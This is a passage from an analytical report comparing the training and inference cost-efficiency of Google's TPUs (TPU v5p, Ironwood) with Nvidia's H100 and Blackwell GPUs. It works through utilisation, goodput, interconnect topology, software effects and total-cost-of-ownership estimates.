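The GPU run cost 2.12 times as much as the TPU run, because the TPU run was 1.61 times as fast and cost 24% less per hour. The last two rows, which are derived from the others, show that each H100 was nonetheless 27% faster than each TPU. The TPU job took 13.4 chip-hours and the GPU job 10.8, but the TPU job cost less because Google charged 2.6 times as much for an hour of an H100 as for an hour of a TPU.

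Kishnani and colleagues chose the two configurations because they cost about the same per hour, which is a fair basis for comparing value. However, the result depends on Google's list prices for customers without a long-term contract. If an H100 had cost $5.20 an hour, the two jobs would have cost the same.

Software also favoured the TPU. The TPU program was compiled, which merges many small operations into a few large ones and so reduces reads and writes to memory. The GPU program ran uncompiled, one operation at a time, because the team had trouble combining PyTorch's compiler with Gemma 4's unusual attention layers. Compiling would have had to make the GPU run 2.12 times as fast to cancel the TPU's whole saving. The study did not test a compiled GPU program, so the actual speedup is unknown.

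The reported speeds allow an estimate of utilisation. Ordinary training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 to compute the output, 2 to pass the error back through the layers and 2 to work out the changes to the weights. Kishnani and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. That removes nearly all of the last part and leaves about 4 FLOP per parameter, or 1.24 × 10¹¹ per token. Utilisation is then

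**TPU v5p: 763 × 1.24 × 10¹¹ ÷ (4 × 4.59 × 10¹⁴) = 5.2%**

**H100: 486 × 1.24 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 3.0%**

Both are far below the 30% that Patel and colleagues give as a rule of thumb for GPUs. Padding may account for much of the shortfall. Multiplying the TPU's reported speed by its running time gives about 9.2 million tokens, or roughly 920 per example. The maximum length was 4,096 tokens according to the study's list of settings and 3,072 according to its description of the data. If the TPU padded every example to the maximum with blank tokens, it processed 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as the reported speed implies, and its arithmetic units ran at 17 to 23% of their peak.

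The TPU runs probably used padding, because the TPU's compiler has to rebuild the program whenever the shape of the data changes. Uncompiled GPU code can pad each batch just to the length of its longest example. The GPU's figure would be 10 to 13% with full padding and stays at 3% with none. Packing several short examples into one sequence would speed up whichever chip was processing more padding. If that was the TPU, the study understates what the TPU can do.

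The two runs also produced different models. The TPU run trained only on the answers, about 15% of the tokens, while the GPU run trained on the questions too. On a test of 156 circuit-design problems, the GPU-trained model solved 70% on the first attempt and the TPU-trained model solved 64%. Kishnani and colleagues consider that gap to be within normal variation between runs. They spent about a week rewriting the training program for TPUs, and at a saving of $63 per run, it would take many runs to recover the cost of that work.

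Pretraining differs from this fine-tuning job in most of the ways that affect cost. In pretraining, developers fill every sequence with text, update all the weights and spread the work over thousands of chips, so software tuning and the links between chips matter far more. The 2.12 figure is good evidence about small fine-tuning jobs at Google's list prices in mid-2026.

### How much depends on software

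In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University measured how much tuning alone can change speed. They collected detailed recordings of training and inference runs, including runs on Google's Trillium (TPU v6e) and Nvidia's A100. The TPU came out four years after the GPU and has almost three times its peak BF16 throughput, so the comparison cannot show which company makes the better chip for its time. It does give utilisation for both chips, which is rare.

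| Task | Trillium utilisation | A100 utilisation | Trillium's speed relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 4.9% | 3.0 |
| Training a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 7.8% | 4.9% | 39.9 |

These numbers are inconsistent. With equal numbers of chips, relative speed should equal the ratio of the chips' peak speeds times the ratio of their utilisations. That would make Trillium about 31 times as fast on the Llama model and about 5 times as fast on the DeepSeek model.

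The method explains at least part of the mismatch. Ding and colleagues divide a TPU's arithmetic by the time it spent doing arithmetic, but they divide a GPU's by the length of the whole training step, including waiting, which gives a lower figure for the same behaviour. Each number is also an average over all submitted runs, which differ in their settings and include badly tuned ones. The Llama task processes only 2,048 tokens per step, too few to keep a cluster busy. Neither the tenfold gap in utilisation nor the fortyfold gap in speed is reliable enough to use in an estimate of training cost.

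The group's work on links between chips is more informative. Ding and colleagues fed the recordings into a simulator and doubled the speed of the fast links, leaving the arithmetic as measured. In training, the time saved on Trillium was up to 23 times that saved on the A100, though ratios this large arise when the GPU gains almost nothing. Trillium had more to gain because its links run at 100 GB/s, against 300 GB/s for the A100's, and because its messages often have to pass through other chips. The A100 cluster gained most from enlarging its scale-up domain, the set of GPUs joined by fast links, which originally held only four. Doubling it shortened the training step by about half on the two smaller tasks. Google has already addressed the TPU's slower links by giving TPU 8t twice Ironwood's link bandwidth within a pod.

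The clearest result comes from GPUs alone. Ding and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 16 A100s with two widely used programs, TorchTitan and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. For each, an AI agent tried 15 configurations, varying how the program divided the model and the data among the chips. The best step time was 1.50 seconds with TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds with Megatron-LM, a 3.4-fold difference on identical hardware. When Megatron-LM used TorchTitan's best settings, its step took 1.3 seconds.

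A larger job would probably show a smaller spread, because overheads dominate in a job this small. Even so, the spread is larger than any difference in price-performance found in the tests of contemporary chips. A comparison that doesn't tune both sides equally well may measure the engineers' effort more than the chips. The Gemma study may have this problem, because its GPU run was uncompiled. MLPerf is less likely to have it, because Google and Nvidia each tune their own entries to win.

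### Running models on Ironwood and Blackwell

The most detailed comparison of Ironwood with Blackwell covers inference. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published results for the open model Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark for running models. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They combined the measured speeds with modelled hourly costs for a large customer that buys its chips.

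The cost per token depends on whether an operator serves a few users quickly or many users slowly. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, so Ironwood produced 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 52% more than the B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, it produced 50% more than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

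Hourly cost explains most of this. At the slower setting, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens a second per chip, only about 5% more than either GPU. SemiAnalysis puts Google's internal cost for an Ironwood at $1.03 an hour. Given that figure, the published ratios imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for a customer using Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, the same costs imply that Ironwood was about 14% slower per chip than the B200. The B300 does worst per dollar in these tests because it costs more than the B200 and is hardly faster in FP8.

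At the setting that gave Ironwood its largest leads, 50% and 96%, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When Ibarra and colleagues compared the chips at equal total response times, Ironwood cost 8% less than the B200 at a median of 20 seconds, but the B200 was cheaper at around 30 seconds.

The test also left out techniques in which Nvidia is ahead. Blackwell can run the model in the FP4 number format with some loss of quality, while Ironwood doesn't support FP4. Nvidia's racks also support disaggregated serving, in which separate groups of chips process prompts and generate answers. Google does this internally, but its software for customers did not yet support it well. At medium response times, a GB300 rack with disaggregated serving delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood without it, even when Ironwood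 was priced at Google's internal cost. As of September, Ibarra and colleagues expected Ironwood to become competitive once Google released better software.

Google's engineers had helped prepare the TPU software, and the work on this one model took hundreds of hours. The results show Ironwood's performance after careful tuning, and a customer with a different model may at first get much less.

### From inference to training

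Inference benchmarks are directly relevant to one part of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. The chip generates each attempt one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed.

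In pretraining the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and reuse each weight many times after reading it. Arithmetic and the links between chips therefore limit its speed. A chip can do well at inference and poorly at pretraining, or the reverse, so a 50% lead in InferenceX is weak evidence for a 50% lead in pretraining.

Ironwood did best at the slow, cheap end of the InferenceX results, which is probably the most relevant part for reinforcement learning because no user is waiting. Slow generation still slows training if the chips that update the weights have to wait for the last attempt to finish. Google avoided most of this wait in November's MLPerf round by generating and learning at the same time, and its training chips were idle for less than 3% of the run.

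That round included a new reinforcement learning test with Qwen3.5 397B, the model used in InferenceX. Google finished in 18.02 minutes with 640 Ironwood chips, or 192 chip-hours. CoreWeave finished in 22.78 minutes with 256 GB200s, or 97 chip-hours. The two runs would cost the same if an hour of GB200 cost about twice as much as an hour of Ironwood. The InferenceX figures imply that an hour of the closely related B200 costs only 1.4 times as much.

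The cluster sizes differ too much for a firm comparison, though the result looks bad for Ironwood. Adding chips speeds this test up only a little. Nvidia's entry with 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes, or 178 chip-hours, nearly twice as many as a smaller cluster of slower GB200s needed. Google's run also finished at 76.5% accuracy, well above the 69% target, so it may have done more training than the test required. An Ironwood entry with 256 chips would allow a much better comparison.

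The DeepSeek-V3 results are better evidence for pretraining, and combining them with the hourly costs implied by InferenceX gives a rough estimate of price-performance. If GB300 costs the same per hour as B300, it costs a customer 1.87 times as much per hour as Ironwood, and costs Google 2.19 times as much. At 80 to 90% of GB300's speed, Ironwood would then do 1.5 to 1.7 times as much pretraining per dollar for a customer, and 1.8 to 2.0 times as much for Google. The speeds come from runs of a few minutes, and the costs, which are less certain, come from a model.

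## What large training runs report about utilisation

If a chip costs half as much per hour as a rival with the same peak performance but reaches half the utilisation, training on it costs the same. Ironwood's peak is close to Blackwell's and its hourly cost is much lower, so its advantage in training depends mainly on utilisation. SemiAnalysis assumes Ironwood can reach 40% utilisation where Nvidia's GPUs reach 30%, but in published results for mixture-of-experts models, the two chips are roughly level.

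### The published figures

The best-known figures come from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips at 46% utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s at 38 to 43%. In *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025) cite both runs and put the usual range for large-scale training at 35 to 45%. In their short tests at the cloud company Lambda, tuning raised Llama 3.1 405B from 29% to 53% on 128 Blackwell GPUs. Smaller jobs can reach high utilisation with less tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 56% for training runs on 128 H100s.

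Utilisation is much lower for mixture-of-experts models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a pretraining run of about 235,000 A100-hours that averaged 21%, with 31% in its best stretches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger run by the start-up Reflection, which averaged 18% on 6,144 GB300s. Its Beam model has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Utilisation drops similarly on TPUs. In TPU v5p benchmark results collected by Wizwand, the two best programs reached 62 to 66% on the dense Llama 2 7B and 31 to 32% on the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 30B.

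Google has published no utilisation figure for Ironwood, but one can be derived. Liang and Mehta, in *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*, report that 256 Ironwoods trained DeepSeek-V3 at 3,307 tokens a second per chip. NVIDIA's *Performance* page lists both tokens and FLOP per second for the same model on 256 GB300s, which gives the arithmetic per token:

**DeepSeek-V3: 1,635 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 6,288 tokens/s = 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token**

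**Ironwood: 3,307 × 2.6 × 10¹¹ ÷ (4.61 × 10¹⁵) = 18.6%**

This assumes Google also trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Longer sequences need more arithmetic per token, so the true figure would be higher if Google used them.

| Model | Type | Chips | Format | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, full run | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B, full run | Dense | up to 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38–43% |
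| *Deep Ignorance*, full runs | Dense | 128 H100 | BF16 | 56% |
| EngGPT2, full run | Mixture of experts | A100 | BF16 | 21% |
| Beam, full run | Mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B, test | Dense | 256 TPU v5p | BF16 | 62–66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, test | Dense | 128 Blackwell | BF16 | 53% |
| Qwen3 30B, test | Mixture of experts | 512 TPU v5p | BF16 | 31–32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | Mixture of experts | 256 Ironwood | BF16 | 29% |
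| DeepSeek-V3, test | Mixture of experts | 256 Ironwood | FP8 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3, test | Mixture of experts | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 33% |

The number format greatly affects these percentages. FP8 made DeepSeek-V3 train 1.28 times as fast on Ironwood, but utilisation fell from 29% to 19% because FP8 also doubles the chip's peak. NVIDIA measured a similar speedup of 1.28 to 1.37 times on the B200. Some researchers avoid the apparent drop in utilisation by dividing throughput by the BF16 peak whatever the format, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does. By that method, GB300's utilisation would be 65% instead of 33%.

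Vendors' tests also make the chips look faster than they are in practice. At its steady speed, Beam's run did about 470 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, less than a third of what Nvidia reports for DeepSeek-V3 on the same chip. Beam's run used BF16 instead of FP8, which explains a factor of perhaps 1.3. The rest comes from its different model, 24 times as many GPUs and less tuning.

The companies whose utilisation figures would matter most do not publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose neither utilisation nor goodput for their current models. Google discloses goodput for some Gemini runs but not utilisation. Its guides to training on Ironwood, such as *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs* (Yu and Berry, 2026), describe tuning methods but do not give the utilisation they achieve.

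### Goodput

Google reported goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and 93% for Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. Beam's run on GB300s had a goodput of 77% over 21.9 days.

The two companies define goodput in similar ways, but they may not count the same losses. Jouppi and colleagues describe the lost share as time spent recovering from errors and failures. Reflection divides the time spent on steps kept in the finished model by the run's total length, including 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other work. Without those days, Beam's goodput is about 83%. Goodput reached 92% in the last 3.4 days, after Reflection had retuned its failure alerts, changed how often it saved the model and improved its detection of faulty hardware.

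Goodput understates the training time lost to restarts. Beam's run recovered from 103 interruptions, roughly one every five hours. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection counts that slow period as lower utilisation, so its average utilisation was 18%, compared with a steady level of 21%. The average is therefore the right figure to multiply by goodput, which gives 14% of peak. Google's definition doesn't specify whether such a warm-up counts as lower utilisation or lower goodput.

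Differences between the operators, rather than the chips, probably explain most of the gap between 77% and 93%. Reflection lost time to faulty network cards, expired login credentials and power failures that stopped its whole fleet. It was also training its first open model, whereas Google had been training on its own pods for years.

TPUs have one advantage in reliability: the optical switches that join racks into a pod, which use small mirrors to redirect light between fibres. Each rack is a cube of 64 chips. When a cube fails, the switches bypass it and connect a spare cube from elsewhere in the pod (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025, *From silicon to softmax*). A full Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers. If each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. But on average only two or three of the 144 cubes would be down, so a few spares are enough. Swapping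 in spares helps most with long jobs that fill much of a pod. In a GPU cluster, a spare can take over at full link speed only within its own rack.

Both systems hold chips in reserve. Reflection gave its main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and left the other eight for repairs and low-priority work. Jouppi and colleagues describe an Ironwood pod that runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, which leaves 1,024 of its 9,216 chips spare. Both reserves are 11% of the chips, and neither utilisation nor goodput includes them. Unless the spare chips do other useful work, a buyer should add their cost to the hourly cost of the chips running the main jobs.

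### Torus and switched networks

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a rack through switches, so data goes from any GPU to any other in one hop, at up to 900 GB/s in each direction. Ironwood's wraparound grid, called a torus, gives each chip 600 GB/s in all, but a message to a distant chip uses capacity on every link along its route.

TPUs pass data through the chips between sender and receiver, which slows all-to-all communication, in which every chip sends data to every other. In a cube of 64 Ironwoods, the average route is three links long, so each chip can send only about 200 GB/s of its own data, less than a quarter of a Blackwell GPU's rate inside its rack. Across a full pod, the average route is about 16 links and the rate falls below 40 GB/s. The optical switches can shorten the longest routes by joining the edges of the grid with a twist, as Patel and colleagues explain, but data must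 still pass through intermediate chips.

Mixture-of-experts models produce this traffic if their experts sit on different chips. At every such layer, each token has to travel to its experts and the results have to come back, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the chips may have to wait. In *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues at Google report that this exchange was a large bottleneck when they trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 64 Ironwoods, and that they could not fix it. They got their best speed by leaving the tokens in place and moving the weights. Each chip stores a slice of every layer and collects the remaining slices just before it needs them.

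Liang and Mehta used the same method for DeepSeek-V3. It suits a torus because chips can pass the slices from neighbour to neighbour and keep every link busy, but it moves all the experts' weights, including those that few tokens need. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB in FP8, so collecting them once takes an Ironwood at least 1.1 seconds, and training normally does it twice per step. At 3,307 tokens a second, each chip must process more than 7,000 tokens per step to hide those transfers. A large batch easily provides that many tokens per chip on a few hundred chips, but this gets harder when a developer spreads the same batch over thousands.

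The torus is better when heavy traffic has to reach beyond 72 chips. An Ironwood can receive weights at up to 600 GB/s anywhere in its pod, whereas a GPU receives data from other racks at 50 GB/s in Reflection's cluster and 100 GB/s in Nvidia's recommended design. This favours TPUs for very large dense models that a developer must divide among hundreds of chips. The advantage matters less when the traffic between racks is light enough to overlap with arithmetic. Nvidia kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU on DeepSeek-V3 when it scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

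### Software and model shapes

GPUs use some of the same processing units for arithmetic and communication, so each can slow the other. Reflection found that one minor routine occupied so many units that data transfers stalled, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%. TPUs can run transfers on separate small processors called SparseCores. Jajoo and colleagues used them to cut step time by 22% on a dense model and by 15% on the mixture-of-experts model, but by only 5% on a dense model with inputs of 128,000 tokens. SparseCores give TPUs an advantage when there is enough arithmetic to do while the transfers run.

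On TPUs, Google's XLA compiler does much of the tuning, and developers write critical routines by hand when XLA handles them badly. GPU developers have more ready-made routines, but these don't guarantee good results. *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training*, from PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius, reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s at 918 tokens a second per GPU, or about 5% utilisation. Nvidia gets 4,912 on the similar GB200. Software also accounts for much of the apparent progress in hardware. Nvidia advertises GB300 as nearly three times as fast as early GB200 results on this model, but with current software GB300 is only 1.28 times as fast as GB200.

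With public software, GPUs therefore have the advantage for a team without specialists. Google has its own compiler engineers, and Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic has hired some of them, so both companies can probably get better performance from TPUs than outsiders have reported.

A model's dimensions also affect utilisation, as with the narrow attention heads of gpt-oss-120B. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to Google's open training program, recommends multiples of 256 for a model's main widths on Trillium and Ironwood. Reflection's early models had attention heads 256 wide, but the attention routine it wanted to use on Blackwell had a bug at that width, so Beam has heads 128 wide. The narrower heads did not reduce quality on GPUs, but they fit Ironwood's 256-by-256 grid poorly.

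FP8 adds another mismatch. The format covers a narrow range, so software rescales groups of numbers before rounding them, and DeepSeek's recipe uses groups of 128. In the discussion below Liang and Mehta's post, a developer who tried this on Ironwood reported that the multiplication took eight times as many cycles as in BF16, because splitting it into small pieces left the grid filling and draining 92% of the time. Google's engineers confirmed the analysis and recommended groups of at least 512, or a single scale for each row or column. Blackwell handles small groups in hardware, and TPU 8t will as well. Until then, this favours Nvidia only for developers whose models need fine-grained scaling to train well.

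### Testing the 30% and 40% assumption

Patel and colleagues estimated, rather than measured, that skilled TPU teams could achieve 40%. Their reasons were the skill of those teams and the inflated stated peaks of GPUs. *Deep Ignorance* supports the second reason, citing the same practical limit for the H100 as they did, 80% of its stated peak.

A utilisation of 30% is a fair middle value for GPUs. Dense models exceed it, well-tuned FP8 tests of DeepSeek-V3 reach 26 to 33%, and Beam fell well short of it. For TPUs, 40% is consistent with results for dense models on older chips, but no public result for Ironwood comes near that figure.

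The ratio of TPU to GPU utilisation matters more than either level because it determines which chip is cheaper. The assumption implies that TPUs use 1.33 times as large a share of their peak as GPUs do. On DeepSeek-V3, the evidence suggests that TPUs use a slightly smaller share than GPUs. Liang and Mehta's 18.6% for TPUs was already public in March 2026, when *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reported 1,233 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 25% of peak, for GB300. Those figures give a ratio of 0.75. Google's software then improved faster than Nvidia's. In November's MLPerf round, Ironwood ran at 80 to 90% of GB300's speed. Its FP8 peak is 92% of GB300's, so the ratio was 0.87 to 0.98 if both used FP8.

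DeepSeek-V3 is a hard test for a TPU because its developers designed it for Nvidia GPUs and it depends on all-to-all traffic. Small dense models suit TPUs better. Training Llama 2 7B on TPU v5p reached 62 to 66% utilisation, compared with the 55% that Lowman and colleagues reached with the similar Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2. The TPU results come from an older TPU and far more chips, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

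Equal utilisation is therefore the better default assumption for an outside customer training a mixture-of-experts model. Assuming 30% for both chips, instead of 40% for Ironwood, reduces Ironwood's estimated training work per dollar by a quarter. A utilisation ratio of 1.33 is plausible for Google, which can design Gemini to fit its chips, and perhaps for Anthropic, but neither has published figures to confirm it.

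## What models of total cost of ownership show

In the best-known estimate of Ironwood's price-performance in training, Patel and colleagues calculated in November 2025 that Anthropic pays 52% less per effective FLOP on Ironwood than it would on Nvidia's GB300, so a dollar would buy about twice as much training. They estimated the hourly costs and assumed 40% utilisation on TPUs and 30% on GPUs. If both chips reached the same utilisation, a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much training on Ironwood at the same hourly costs.

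### From purchase price to hourly cost

A cost model starts with the cost of a server's parts, such as processors, memory, circuit boards and cooling. The modeller adds each supplier's margin to get the price an operator pays, then adds the network and storage that join the servers into a cluster. The building and its power equipment are listed separately because they last much longer than the chips. The modeller then adds electricity, repairs, staff and taxes. Dividing the yearly total by the number of chips and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives dollars per chip-hour.

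Useful life and financing enter the model together. A purchase has to earn back its price over its life, plus a return for whoever financed it. The share of the price that it must earn each year is the capital recovery factor:

**capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

where r is the yearly return and n is the life in years. A return of 9% over five and a half years gives a factor of 0.24.

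Public figures are enough to do the calculation roughly for a GB200. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that a rack of 72 costs a large cloud company $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. The recovery factors, electricity price and average load come from an open cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre by the research organisation Epoch AI. The building cost is the midpoint of Nesov's range of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt.

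| Cost of a GB200 | Inputs | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, network and storage | $3.9 million per 72 GPUs, factor 0.24 | 1.48 |
| Building and power equipment | $12.5 billion per 400,000 GPUs, factor 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Electricity | 2.5 kW at 71% average load, 8.34 cents per kWh | 0.15 |
| Total | | about 2.10 |

Repairs, staff and taxes would add a little. The total falls between two SemiAnalysis figures for the same chip, about $2.29 in November 2025 and $1.86 in July 2026.

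Equipment makes up 71% of this cost and electricity only 7%, and the proportions were similar for the previous generation. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts an eight-GPU H100 server at $7,025 a month in capital costs and $1,871 in hosting, or a total of $1.52 per GPU-hour. An ordinary server without GPUs cost $301 in capital and $220 in hosting. Running data centres cheaply therefore saves a much smaller share of the cost of GPU servers than of ordinary servers, while a lower chip price saves a much larger share.

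### Who makes the models, and what outsiders can check

SemiAnalysis sells its *AI Cloud TCO Model* as a spreadsheet to cloud operators, investors and companies that buy computing. It covers Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Clients can change its assumptions about debt, depreciation, electricity, repairs and hardware lifespan. The research firm Creative Strategies licenses a competing model to institutions.

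Some clients also have an interest in the results. The cloud company Nebius reports in *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* that it commissioned SemiAnalysis to compare its costs with other providers' and was cheapest in all three workloads. Such a result may be correct, but a reader should check the inputs before relying on it.

Most inputs on the Nvidia side can be checked. Epoch AI takes electricity prices from US government statistics, construction costs from a published index and equipment lifetimes partly from company accounts. But its server and network prices come from SemiAnalysis, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that they are right. The broker Bernstein's estimate is a better check. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports it as $3.4 million for the computing hardware in a GB200 rack, which is 10% above Patel and Nishball's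 figure.

Google does not publish what it pays Broadcom, and Anthropic does not publish what it pays Google. Patel and colleagues estimate that the 400,000 Ironwood TPUs Anthropic bought cost about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. This estimate also comes from SemiAnalysis, so nearly every cost comparison of Ironwood with Blackwell relies on one firm's knowledge of the supply chain.

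### The arithmetic behind the factor of two

Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's hourly cost for an Ironwood is about 44% below that of a GB200. Anthropic pays an estimated $1.60 an hour for the Ironwoods it rents from Google, which is 30% below the cost of a GB200 and 41% below that of a GB300. Those percentages imply hourly costs of $2.29 for a GB200, $2.71 for a GB300 and $1.28 for an Ironwood at Google. The GB200 figure is close to the one in Patel and Nishball's 2025 study, where an H100 cost $1.42 an hour and a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much, or about $2.27.

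The cost formula then gives the cost of sustaining 10¹⁵ effective FLOP/s for an hour, using FP8 peaks and assuming equal goodput:

**GB300 at 30%: $2.71 ÷ (5.0 × 0.30) = $1.81**

**Ironwood at 30%, customer: $1.60 ÷ (4.6 × 0.30) = $1.16**

**Ironwood at 40%, customer: $1.60 ÷ (4.6 × 0.40) = $0.87**

**Ironwood at 30%, Google: $1.28 ÷ (4.6 × 0.30) = $0.93**

**Ironwood at 40%, Google: $1.28 ÷ (4.6 × 0.40) = $0.70**

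At equal utilisation, a customer gets 1.6 times as much training per dollar on Ironwood as on a GB300, and Google gets 2.0 times as much. If Ironwood runs at 40% utilisation and the GB300 at 30%, the ratio rises to 2.1 for the customer and 2.6 for Google.

The break-even utilisations against a GB300 at 30% also have to allow for the difference in peaks:

**Customer: 30% × (1.60 ÷ 2.71) × (5.0 ÷ 4.6) = 19%**

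**Google: 30% × (1.28 ÷ 2.71) × (5.0 ÷ 4.6) = 15%**

These low thresholds are the most robust part of the result. Google could use its chips half as well as a GPU owner and still pay no more for training. GB300 reached 33% on DeepSeek-V3, which raises the customer's threshold to 21%. Ironwood reached 18.6% on the same model, so on those vendors' tests a customer would have done slightly better with GB300. Google's later software removed that deficit.

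The customer's factor of two therefore depends on TPUs achieving higher utilisation than GPUs, while Google's does not. If Ironwood reaches 87 to 98% of GB300's utilisation, as inferred from MLPerf, the factor at 2025 costs is 1.4 to 1.5 for a customer and 1.7 to 1.9 for Google.

The customer's advantage also depends on which Nvidia system the TPU is compared with. GB200 has the same FP8 peak as GB300 and costs less, so at equal utilisation the advantage over it is only a factor of 1.3. GB300 is the better comparison in practice, because it trained DeepSeek-V3 1.28 times as fast as GB200 for 19% more money.

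A customer's alternative may be to rent GPUs rather than own them. The $1.60 includes Google's profit, but the $2.71 includes no profit for a cloud company. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the rent of a GB300 on a five-year contract at about $3.50 an hour, or $0.70 per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of FP8 peak. At that rent, the GB300 costs 2.0 times as much per unit of peak compute as Ironwood at $1.60, so Ironwood is cheaper even at equal utilisation. However, the two prices are six months apart, and GPU rents rose in between.

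Patel and colleagues also place Anthropic's price at the bottom of the range they had heard, and describe it as a reward for large orders and technical feedback. A customer paying $2.50 per Ironwood-hour, with the same utilisation on both chips, would have no advantage over one that owned GB300s.

### The 2026 figures

The 2026 inference test by Ibarra and colleagues uses hourly costs of $1.03 for Google and about $1.21 for a developer that buys Ironwoods. These are lower than the 2025 costs. The $1.21 does not mean that Anthropic's $1.60 has fallen, because the $1.60 is a rental price that includes Google's return as owner.

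GPU costs fell as well. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* lists July 2026 costs to a large cloud company that owns the chips of $1.17 for an H100, $1.86 for a GB200 and $2.31for a GB300. These are 15 to 19% below the 2025 figures, and Ironwood's internal cost fell by 20%. Cheaper hardware is an unlikely explanation, since Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold over the year to May. A change in an assumption common to all the chips, such as a longer life or a lower return, would better explain the declines.

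| | Customer renting, 2025 | Google, 2025 | Customer buying, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, dollars per hour | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| GB300, dollars per hour | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Advantage at equal utilisation | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Advantage at 40% against 30% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Advantage at the MLPerf ratio | 1.4–1.5 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.8–2.0 |
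| Break-even utilisation | 19% | 15% | 17% | 15% |

Google's advantage hardly changed over the year because both sides' costs fell together. The customer's advantage grew, mainly because the 2026 figure is for a customer who buys the chips, while the 2025 figure is for one who rents them.

### How much of the gap is Nvidia's margin

In *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, Nesov calculates that avoiding Nvidia's margin saves at most about 25% of the cost of computing, even though Nvidia's customers pay about four times what its products cost to supply.

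The Nvidia servers in a one-gigawatt site cost about $20 billion. A 70% margin on all of that would be $14 billion, or $2.8 billion a year over five years. An AI company pays a cloud provider roughly $12 billion a year for the gigawatt, so removing the whole margin would save about a quarter. Nesov calls this an upper limit because Nvidia's margin probably does not apply to every part of the servers. Bernstein independently estimated a similar share, putting Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of spending on AI data centres.

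The percentage depends on which total the margin is divided by. At SemiAnalysis' 2025 cost of $2.29 per GPU-hour, 400,000 GB200s cost their owner $8.0 billion a year, and the $2.8 billion margin is 35% of that. Nesov's total is higher partly because it includes the cloud provider's profit.

Nesov's limit of 25% or even 35% is compatible with Google's 44% saving per chip because Nesov compares gigawatts, while Patel and colleagues compare chips. An Ironwood site needs 1.2 to 1.65 kW per chip, against 2.5 kW for a GB200, so a gigawatt runs 610,000 to 830,000 Ironwoods. At Google's cost of $1.28 an hour per chip, those Ironwoods cost $6.8 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Google therefore pays between 15% less and 16% more per gigawatt than the owner of GB200s, which is well within Nesov's limit.

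However, that gigawatt provides 1.4 to 1.9 times the peak FP8 performance of a gigawatt of GB200s. Dividing this by the relative cost gives about 1.65 times as much peak performance per dollar at either end of the range. Nesov's limit covers only the saving from lower margins, but most of Google's advantage per gigawatt comes from getting more computing from the same amount of power.

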